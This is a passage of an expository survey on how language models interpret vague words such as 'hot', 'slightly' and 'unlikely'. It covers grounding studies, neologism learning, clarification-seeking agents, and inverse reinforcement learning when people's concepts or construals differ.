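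Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's words themselves, as they would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. On their account, the people who guessed from Qwen3's clues also supplied the meaning. They do not deny that people learn things from chatbots. The dispute would not change any score in the game. Either way, if a model describes a child's temperature as "high", the user can ask for the number and the basis for comparison.

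### Concepts without sensation

A different objection is that a system that has never felt heat lacks part of the concept "hot". Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a general version of this idea in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words. People had rated general qualities, such as how exciting or easy to imagine each thing was, and how much they experienced it through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions.

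The models agreed with people most on general qualities, less on the senses and least on bodily actions. Because people also disagree with each other, the researchers checked whether agreement between a model and a person was lower than agreement between two people. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Type of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
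|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Bodily actions | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone captures much of a concept but leaves out a considerable part that depends on sensing and moving. GPT-4's results complicate this conclusion, because it has no body yet was the only model to succeed on any of the senses or bodily actions. Its ratings for touch agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than people's ratings agreed with one another.

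GPT-4's training included pictures, and the researchers think this helped. Its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on qualities linked to vision, and how strongly a quality was linked to vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. But the newer models may have differed in other ways, such as size and training text, and the companies have published too little for outsiders to isolate the effect of pictures. If pictures did help with touch, a system could gain some knowledge of one sense from another.

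Research on blindness also suggests that people can learn about a sense they lack. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colours much as sighted people do. These people had their other senses and a lifetime of conversation with sighted people, so they are only partly comparable to a model trained on text.

The weak results for bodily actions have two possible explanations, and the ratings do not show which is right. People may seldom describe such actions in writing, in which case more descriptions or video could help. Or knowledge of them may depend more on having a body.

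They also do not include a question about temperature. People rated how much they experienced a thing through touch, not how hot it had to be before they would call it hot. A model could know that people experience soup mainly by taste and still misjudge when it is too hot to eat. But people can report when soup is too hot, and a thermometer can record its temperature. A model could learn the threshold from those records without ever feeling the heat that led people to give those answers.

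## "Slightly", "unlikely" and "short": what language models do with vague instructions

The best models in the Wavelength tests placed words on a scale roughly where people did. A model that manages a budget or a schedule must also act on such words. If a user asks it to raise spending "slightly", it has to pick an amount, and the user may see only the result. Researchers have measured the amounts models choose and the probabilities they attach to words such as "unlikely". Others have tried to avoid the problem by teaching a model a new word from examples, or by having it ask the user what they meant.

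### "Slightly" more time on innovation

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, an imaginary planning task. Architects divided their time among three activities, including innovation, and the shares had to add up to 100 percent. Each instruction asked for more innovation, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The model then entered new shares with a software tool.

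Some instructions gave a starting share, from 0 to 89 percent, and others did not mention the current share. Tabach ran each combination 30 times at each of two settings for randomness, for a total of 6,620 runs including the controls. The figures here are for the less random setting, but the main patterns were the same in both.

Without a starting share, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 percent, and the stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 percent. "Moderately" gave 45 percent, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have treated it as an instruction to keep things moderate.

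These instructions did not include the starting percentage, and "slightly more" than 10 percent is a different share from "slightly more" than 60 percent. The model may use 50 percent for any small or unclear increase. Tabach did not test an instruction without an intensity word, which would have helped check this.

When the instruction did give a starting share, that share explained far more of the variation in the final share (0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the word did (0.079). Tabach concludes that such words are unreliable controls because the same word leads to different actions from different starting points.

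Those two figures are poor evidence for that conclusion, because the final share already includes the starting share. Suppose a perfectly consistent model adds 1 percentage point for the weakest word, 2 for the next, and so on up to 10 for the strongest. From Tabach's ten starting shares, its final shares would range from 1 to 99 percent. On Tabach's measure, which uses the ranks of the final shares, the starting share would explain about 98 percent of the variation and the word about 2 percent, even though each word had the same effect at every starting share.

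The effect of a relative word should probably depend on the starting point anyway. Suppose "slightly" means "by a tenth". Adding a tenth of the current share would raise 80 percent to 88 percent, while adding a tenth of the gap to 100 percent would raise it to 82 percent. Both readings are reasonable, and in both the size of the increase depends on the starting point. Tabach did not test the instructions on people, so the study doesn't show how much the increase should depend on it. A survey with the same ten words is planned.

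The size of the changes is better evidence. From a start of 0 percent, the stronger words raised the share by about 40 points more than the weaker ones. If each word stood for a fixed part of the remaining room, this gap would shrink steadily as the starting share rose. The actual gap shrank much faster:

| Starting share | Actual gap between stronger and weaker words | Gap if words stood for fixed parts of the remaining room |
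|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 40 points | 40 points |
| 50 percent | 5 points | 20 points |
| 75 percent | 0 points | 10 points |

When the starting value was 75 percent, all ten words led to 80 percent. A user who asked for a drastic increase got the same 5 points as one who asked for a slight increase, though another 20 points were available. It is hard to justify this under any reading of the two words, so Tabach's worry is reasonable here even without a human baseline.

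When the share started at 89 percent, the model took no action in 121 of 300 runs. It always made a small increase for the weaker words, up to "moderately", and never acted on "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". When it did not act, it usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100 percent. That is a sensible response to a request for a substantial increase when only 11 points remain, and more useful to the user than a token change. But the model also treated "dramatically" and "drastically" very differently, which few users would expect. It declined to act on "dramatically" in 29 of 30 runs and on "drastically" in only 2. In the other "drastically" runs, it raised the share to about 91 percent.

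The model had no trouble using the tool. In the control runs, the instruction gave an exact figure, and the model entered it every time.

### "Unlikely" as a number

Researchers have studied how people interpret words for probability for longer than they have studied words such as "slightly", so there is a human standard for them. In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies in which people translated such words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared these results with the answers of 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models. They asked each model ten times what probability each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", stood for.

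On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The human average is a poor target here because few people take "possible" to mean about 37 percent. Some take it to mean a probability near zero, and others take it to mean nearly 50 percent.

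Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. Pairs of opposites show the difference. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100:

| Pair | Total for people | Total for models |
|---|---|---|
| "Impossible" and "certain" | 98 | 99.9 |
| "Very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 95.7 |
| "Improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91.3 |
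| "Unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' totals are closer to 100, so their numbers are more consistent with each other than people's are. But the models' numbers still cause misunderstanding. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25 percent chance of a side effect and the patient takes it to mean 18 percent, the patient will be more reassured than the model's estimate justifies.

The models overrated both positive expressions and negative ones such as "unlikely" and "improbable", though Petridis and colleagues emphasise the upward bias for the negative ones. That bias was on average 2.1 points larger than for positive expressions, with a median of 0.9 points, but the difference could be due to chance. It was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers, and the researchers call it suggestive.

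Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers less variable but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

A model could translate "unlikely" into 25 percent and still use the word to describe a probability of 10 percent. Petridis and colleagues therefore added a round-trip test. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number that word stood for. They used 30 numbers and repeated each round trip five times. The error is the average distance between the original number and the one the model returned.

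A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an error of 25. Some error is also unavoidable, because a model has only so many words and numbers that it uses. If it has k possible answers spaced evenly from 0 to 100, each covers a range 100/k wide. The average distance from the middle of such a range is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible error is

25 / k

GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, which gives a minimum of 1.7. The table compares its actual error with those of some other models.

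| Model | Round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

Four small models did worse than the constant answer, and Mistral 7B did no better than chance. The larger models were fairly consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Tabach tested, had more than twice the error of the two larger Claude models, so its coarse treatment of "slightly" and "drastically" may not be typical of larger models.

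Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, but people and models normally use them in statements about something. They cite a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models treated as true. Petridis and colleagues also point out that "more likely" could describe a change from 10 to 15 percent or from 40 to 90 percent. Its meaning, like that of "slightly increase", depends on the starting point, and nobody has yet compared models with people on such phrases.

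### Teaching a model a new word

If a user and a model understand "short" differently, the user could invent a new word, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so a familiar word can hide a difference in meaning. A new word comes without an assumed meaning, and its users can define it through examples. To the objection that existing language can already describe any concept, Hewitt and his co-authors reply that the description may be too long to use, much as conversation would be slow without the word "house".

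Their method is called neologism learning, from the term for a newly coined word. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model turns words. Teaching a model a new word, here written "~short", takes three steps:

1. The researchers add "~short" to the model's vocabulary and copy its first embedding from an existing word that has nothing to do with length.
2. They collect questions that end with "Give me a ~short answer". Each has a preferred response, which is short, and a rejected response, which is the long one the model would normally give.
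3. They train the model on these examples, but allow only the new embedding to change.

In symbols, training looks for the embedding E that minimises

average of L(x, y₁, y₀)

where x is the question, y₁ is the preferred response and y₀ is the rejected one. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y₁ and less likely to produce y₀. The rest of the model is frozen, so its responses to any prompt without the new word stay exactly the same.

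In an early test, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked Google's Gemma model for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. The model never met either requirement. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word they had trained, many more responses were the requested length.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more fully on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They trained each word on 700 questions with three examples each, then tried it on 100 new questions. They reported how much of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples the new word closed:

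gap closed = (new word − usual) / (examples − usual)

| Training examples | Usual average | Average in examples | Gap closed | Average with the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 787 words | 90 words | 105 percent | about 55 words |
| Single sentences | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98 percent | about 2 sentences |
| Long responses | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36 percent | about 1,040 words |

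The word for short responses made the model's responses shorter than the examples. The loss rewards the model for moving away from the long rejected responses as well as towards the short ones, which may explain why its responses became shorter than the examples it was given. The word for long responses worked much less well, though it still added about 260 words.

A new word may not be worth training for a property that people can easily describe. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained the new word "~short" on examples that were meant to be under 50 words long. Mistral 7B normally wrote 303 words. It wrote 53 with the new word and 55 when given the written instruction that had produced the examples. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the written instruction worked better.

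Park and colleagues had started from an exact rule, but many responses were somewhat longer than 50 words. The model had learned a meaning for the new word that was more like the ordinary, vague "short" than a 50-word limit.

The advantage of a new word is clearer when the property is hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time with five examples in its prompt instead. When the goal was short responses, five examples worked better than a new word.

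### Asking the model to define its new word

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what the new words meant, without having given it any definitions. For the word trained on long responses, the model listed synonyms such as "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". For a word trained on incorrect answers, it described responses that show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can give a plausible definition that has nothing to do with its behaviour. The researchers therefore replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own definition and measured the responses again, which they call plug-in evaluation. The results differed sharply between synonyms and longer descriptions:

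| Examples | New word | First synonym | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 105 percent | 36 percent | 110 percent |
| Single sentences | 98 percent | 86 percent | 98 percent |
| Long responses | 36 percent | −1 percent | 39 percent |

A more powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the longer descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Some answers may have shown the behaviour as well as described it, so Gemini may have inferred part of each word's meaning from how Gemma wrote.

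The synonyms for the short-response word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", none of which means "short". The researchers had copied the word's initial embedding from "accurate", so these synonyms probably reflect that starting point more than anything the model learned in training. Even so, asking for an "exact" answer did make responses shorter.

An earlier experiment with single-sentence answers produced the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the word had looked like a mistake. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way that people would not expect. A user who read the definition without testing it would have rejected "lack", and could just as easily accept a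 word that didn't work.

Park and colleagues' model gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for "~short", along with "momentary" and "fleeting", which describe a short time rather than a short text. When asked about the word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented terms such as "poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had only learned to read. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to produce a new word as well as recognise it. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's own summary of the research, it is still unclear when models can describe what they have learned.

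### Asking the user what they meant

Neologism learning needs hundreds of examples, and someone has to decide in advance which responses count as short. Asking the user takes one reply and can reveal the comparison they have in mind. If an architect's manager says "slightly more", the model can ask how many percentage points that means, and Tabach's controls suggest it will then enter the right figure.

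In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They took tasks that AI agents could usually complete, removed one or two important details, and let the agents question a simulated user who knew the full instructions. The table shows the results for 100 tasks that required using software tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

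| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 percent | 47 percent | 78 percent | 73 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 percent | 42 percent | 74 percent | 97 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 percent | 39 percent | 71 percent | 73 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 50 percent |

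Asking questions recovered more than half of the lost success for three of the four models, but it also interrupts people. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and the score rose by 16.7 points.

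Agents may be less likely to notice a vague word than a missing detail. In one set of office tasks, Pu and colleagues either deleted details or replaced them with vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 29.6 percent of cases after deletion and 19.2 percent after vague replacement. The researchers suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident guesses. In *AM-Bench* (2026), however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three of its areas. The two studies define their categories differently, so their results do not show which is worse.

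Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions such as "Who was the president?" When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents received five instructions with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean different actions, and none of the agents pointed out the ambiguity.

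Prompting a model to ask more questions does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards a model separately for choosing when to ask and for asking useful questions. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86 percent of vague instructions and was right 84 percent of the time about whether a question was needed.

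The simulated users in these tests always know the answer, but real users may not. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks, and collected 203 cases in which someone rewrote a request after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, such as a time period or a technical term. Some of these users might have supplied it if asked, but others may have needed to see a wrong answer before they knew what to specify.

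An agent can also state its interpretation and carry on. Wen and colleagues found that the three research agents they tested did this more often than asking the user, though most often the agents did not notice the gap in the request at all. Answer quality still fell when the agents stated an assumption, and in three of four comparisons it fell further than when they noticed nothing. The requests that prompted a stated assumption may have been harder to guess. The agents also went ahead without waiting for a reply, so the user could correct them only after reading a long report. With "slightly", the agent could show the user the new figure before entering it. Someone who cannot say in advance how many points "slightly" means may still recognise that a rise from 50 to 70 percent is too much.

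## Inferring what a person wants when their concepts differ

An AI system can learn from the choices of people who cannot say how much "slightly" is or how warm a "warm" room should be. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) argues that information about people's choices can make up for some of what they fail to put into words. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such information to look for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. It is one approach to value learning, in which an AI learns what people value instead of being given a fixed formula.

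Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already works on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people understand their situation and choose nearly the best action. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) examined what goes wrong when a person plans with a different understanding of the situation from the observer's.

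### Alice and the unlocked building

In one example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery that sells her favourite pastry to a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. Alice does not know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

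Alice is planning with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation. The idea comes from research by Mark Ho and others, who found that people leave out details to save mental effort. In Alice's construal, nobody can walk through any of the buildings.

Standard IRL estimates how probable each reward function R is, given the behaviour:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

To calculate P(behaviour | R), the observer works out what someone with that reward function would probably do in the real city. Rane and colleagues' alternative infers the construal at the same time:

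P(R, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, construal) · P(R, construal)

The observer now works out what someone would do if the city were as they imagine it.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the observer watches Alice on three trips in different neighbourhoods. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is behind an unlocked building and she goes for fast food. When both places seem reachable, she picks the one she prefers 90 percent of the time. When the bakery seems closed off, she always goes for fast food. Multiplying the probabilities of the three trips gives

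| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings uses only the two "yes" rows and gets a probability of 0.009 / 0.09, or 10 percent, that she prefers the bakery. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely gets 0.909 / 1.09, or 83 percent. If Alice did not know about the buildings, only the first trip is evidence of her preference, because it was the only one on which she thought she had a choice.

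Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a system could lose by ignoring the construal. The limit is the product of the largest reward at stake, the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action will lead to, and a factor that grows quickly as future rewards count for more. This factor is 90 if each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, and 9,900 if it counts for 99 percent as much.

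The limit is most informative when the person's errors are small. Alice is completely wrong about what would happen if she tried the door. For an error that large, the limit is higher than the greatest possible loss whenever each step counts for more than half as much as the one before. The evidence that ignoring construals does harm therefore has to come from experiments.

### Simulated walkers and 100 people

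The researchers turned the city into grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had a light blue notch that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. Each of the four types walked through three mazes.

The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but did not understand the notches. This walker reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes and the yellow goal in the other two. The reward-only model inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink.

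This success is unsurprising, because the joint model considered only two construals and every walker used one of them. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model would not be enough in real settings, where people can overlook countless features.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them whether each walker realised that the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. The table shows how many people got the preference right.

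| Walker | Correct about the preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99 percent |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98 percent |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98 percent |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70 percent |

Most people allowed for the walker's construal even in the hard case, but they had read in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and that a goal could then seem out of reach. The study shows that people can make this inference after a strong hint, but not how often they would make it without one.

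The joint model's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for the reward-only model. These figures cover only four scenarios and show little more than which model got the hard one right. Given the percentages in the table, any model that answered with complete confidence would score 0.970 if it was right about all four walkers and 0.757 if it was wrong only about the hard one.

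### A missing fact and a different threshold

Alice lacks a fact. If someone tells her that the building is open, she will go to the bakery. Rane and colleagues' other examples include people who do not apply for financial support because they do not know they are eligible, and a driver who changes lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot. In each case the observer knows something that the person would want to know.

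By contrast, two people who know a room's exact temperature can disagree about whether it is warm without either being mistaken. A system should help Alice by correcting her beliefs about the city. But if it "corrected" a user's threshold for "warm", it would replace what the user wants with what somebody else wants.

The threshold for "warm" also differs from Alice's construal, which concerns what her actions will lead to. The threshold helps determine which results the user is trying to reach, so it is part of the reward function. A system has to infer the threshold together with how much the user cares about reaching it, and the same behaviour can fit several combinations of the two.

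### A room at 19 °C

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for "a warm room". The room is at 15 °C without heating. The user turns the heating up one degree at a time and settles at 19 °C.

The first extra degree costs 1 unit, the second costs 2, the third costs 3, and so on. The user pays for another degree only if the room is not yet warm and the degree is worth more than it costs. At least two descriptions of the user fit:

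- **Low threshold.** The room counts as warm at 19 °C, and each degree up to that point is worth 10 units. The user stops because the room is warm.
- **Weak wish.** The room would count as warm only at 22 °C, but each degree up to that point is worth just 4.5 units. The user stops because the fifth degree would cost 5.

Both descriptions predict 19 °C every evening. If the system starts by considering them equally likely, it will still do so after a thousand evenings at the same prices. A change in the price would separate them:

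| | Usual price | Half price | Double price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Weak wish | 19 °C | 22 °C | 17 °C |

The system could also ask whether the room is warm now, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot asked whether a mug was near a can. The user with a low threshold for "warm" would say yes, and the user who only weakly wants warmth would say no.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person's past but call for different actions. Any method that uses only the record will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. Reliable statements from the person, deliberate changes to the situation, or justified assumptions can remove the ambiguity.

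The system does not need to resolve this ambiguity while heating prices stay the same, because 19 °C suits the user in either case. But if the user moves to a flat where heating is free, a system that wrongly assumes a low threshold will leave the room at 19 °C when the user would choose 22 °C. The opposite mistake would overheat the room.

A third possible user has Alice's problem. This user would pay for 22 °C but believes that the dial stops at 19. Halving the price would not change the setting, so this user would look like the one with the low threshold. Asking whether the room is warm would tell those two apart, but the third user and the one with the weak wish would both answer "no". To distinguish all three, the system needs to ask the question and also change the price, or ask a better question.

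### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Changing the price helps only because the example assumes that users weigh costs against benefits sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what happens without an assumption of this kind. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

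behaviour = p(R)

The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

Take the user who chooses 19 °C at the usual price, 22 °C at half price and 17 °C at double price. Besides the sensible explanation, there are at least three strange ones:

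- The user wants nothing and sets the dial by a fixed routine.
- The user's only wish is to choose exactly these settings at these prices.
- The user wants a cold room and high bills, and always chooses the worst option by that standard.

With the details filled in, each of these explanations can predict the same choices as the sensible one in every possible situation, so no experiment on the user's behaviour can rule it out. Yet a system that accepted the last explanation would cool the room at great expense. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about how people plan, no course of action is safe under every possible reward function. Whatever the system does, its loss under at least one of these functions will be at least half the worst possible loss.

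The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The strange explanations are simple by this measure, because a program can construct the first two from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions, and the third is just the sensible explanation with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

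They argue that a realistic explanation needs a much longer program. The program has to record how strongly each bias affects the person, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This last step is a conjecture and is open to doubt. Human behaviour is very complicated, so even a long program that describes people's wants and mistakes might be the shortest one that generates it. The first two strange explanations would then be slightly longer than the realistic one, because they would need that program plus extra instructions. The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists could describe everything that has ever happened as one enormous starting condition with no laws, yet they still find laws.

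The explanation with the two minus signs is harder to dismiss because it is almost exactly as long as the sensible one, and which is shorter could depend on the programming language. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that in physics, when two theories will always make the same predictions, scientists can use either. But a system that learns preferences also acts on them, and opposite preferences call for opposite actions.

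Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that cannot be learned from observation. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong gave an example close to Alice's case, a complete diagram of an agent in which "knowledge" and "preferences" both feed into its choice of action. If someone erases the labels, the diagram may not show which part was which. He hoped that a fairly small set of assumptions would let researchers use what psychologists have already learned about bias.

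Another approach is to learn the planner from cases where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and takes this approach. For heating, researchers could pay volunteers to reach a given temperature as cheaply as possible and record their mistakes. The learned planner would apply to ordinary users only if people make the same mistakes at home as in the experiment.

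Hardly anyone wants a cold room and high bills, so a designer can reasonably assume from the start that the user at 19 °C does not. Mild assumptions like this make the theorem less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears. But they do not help the designer choose between a low threshold and a weak wish, since ordinary people can have either.

Rane and colleagues' joint model also depends on assumptions. It includes two goals and two construals, and it assumes that walkers head for the goal they prefer if they think they can reach it. Each further construal would add another way to explain the same path, so a model that allowed for every possible misunderstanding could explain almost any behaviour with almost any preference.

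### Drivers who overlook ice

Later research has looked at parts of this problem separately. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed the reward function was known and inferred what a driver tended to overlook. In their simplest test, simulated drivers on a grid gained 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving over ice had no penalty of its own, but 40 percent of the time it made the car slip sideways, possibly into something else.

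One simulated driver tended to ignore ice. The researchers tried to explain its behaviour with standard IRL, which could add a bonus for driving on ice. The best model it found drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had crossed two particular ice patches about equally often, but the IRL model crossed one and largely avoided the other. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better. Still, the test shows that overlooking ice and liking ice can lead to different behaviour, so an observer has some chance of telling them apart.

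The researchers then estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers. They recovered the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones fairly well, but had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car is bad enough that even drivers biased towards ignoring parked cars will usually take them into account, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour. A person's blind spots may therefore be harder to infer when the mistakes they could cause are more serious.

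In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues placed simulated drivers among real traffic in ten scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases for each driver. The researchers have yet to test the method on human drivers or to infer rewards and biases together.

People's behaviour can also change as they learn. A new tenant who tries 17 °C one evening and 23 °C the next may still be finding out how the heating works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how an observer can infer the reward function of someone who chooses badly at first and improves over time. They proved guarantees for some methods in this situation, and proved that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

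### Which comes first, concepts or values?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna et al., 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. In one of its examples, young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could therefore both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about which division is fair.

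Rane, Bruna and their co-authors also use a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and each meaning fits everything the speaker does. They conclude that an AI system's fluent use of a word does not prove that it has the same concept as a person. They recommend linking words to pictures and other sensory input, and letting people and systems correct each other in conversation.

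The juice example, like Alice's, involves someone who is mistaken, so it doesn't cover disagreements over words such as "warm". It also seems unlikely that a system could finish learning a person's concepts before it starts learning their values. The 2023 model infers both together. In Ho's account of construals, people's goals help determine which details they notice, so a system with no information about those goals would have trouble inferring the construal.

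*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) considers cases where neither the person nor the AI system is wrong. For example, someone asks the system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and less text. If the person replies that the result is "too childish", the system cannot tell whether to change the colours, the lettering or the pictures. The paper proposes that the system show how it has interpreted the request, so that the person can correct it directly. It supports this with worked examples from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing.

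They argue that people who use the same word can differ in their thresholds and acceptable ranges, among other things, and that the two sides need to agree only closely enough for the task at hand. A heating system and its user, for example, can ignore any disagreement about what counts as a warm swimming pool. If the system displays "warm: 19 °C or above", the user with the weak wish might reply that warm means 22 °C but that 19 °C will do at current prices. From that reply, the system can learn both the user's threshold and the reason for stopping below it, which it could not learn from any number of dial settings.

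## "Respectful", "natural" and "good" outside familiar situations

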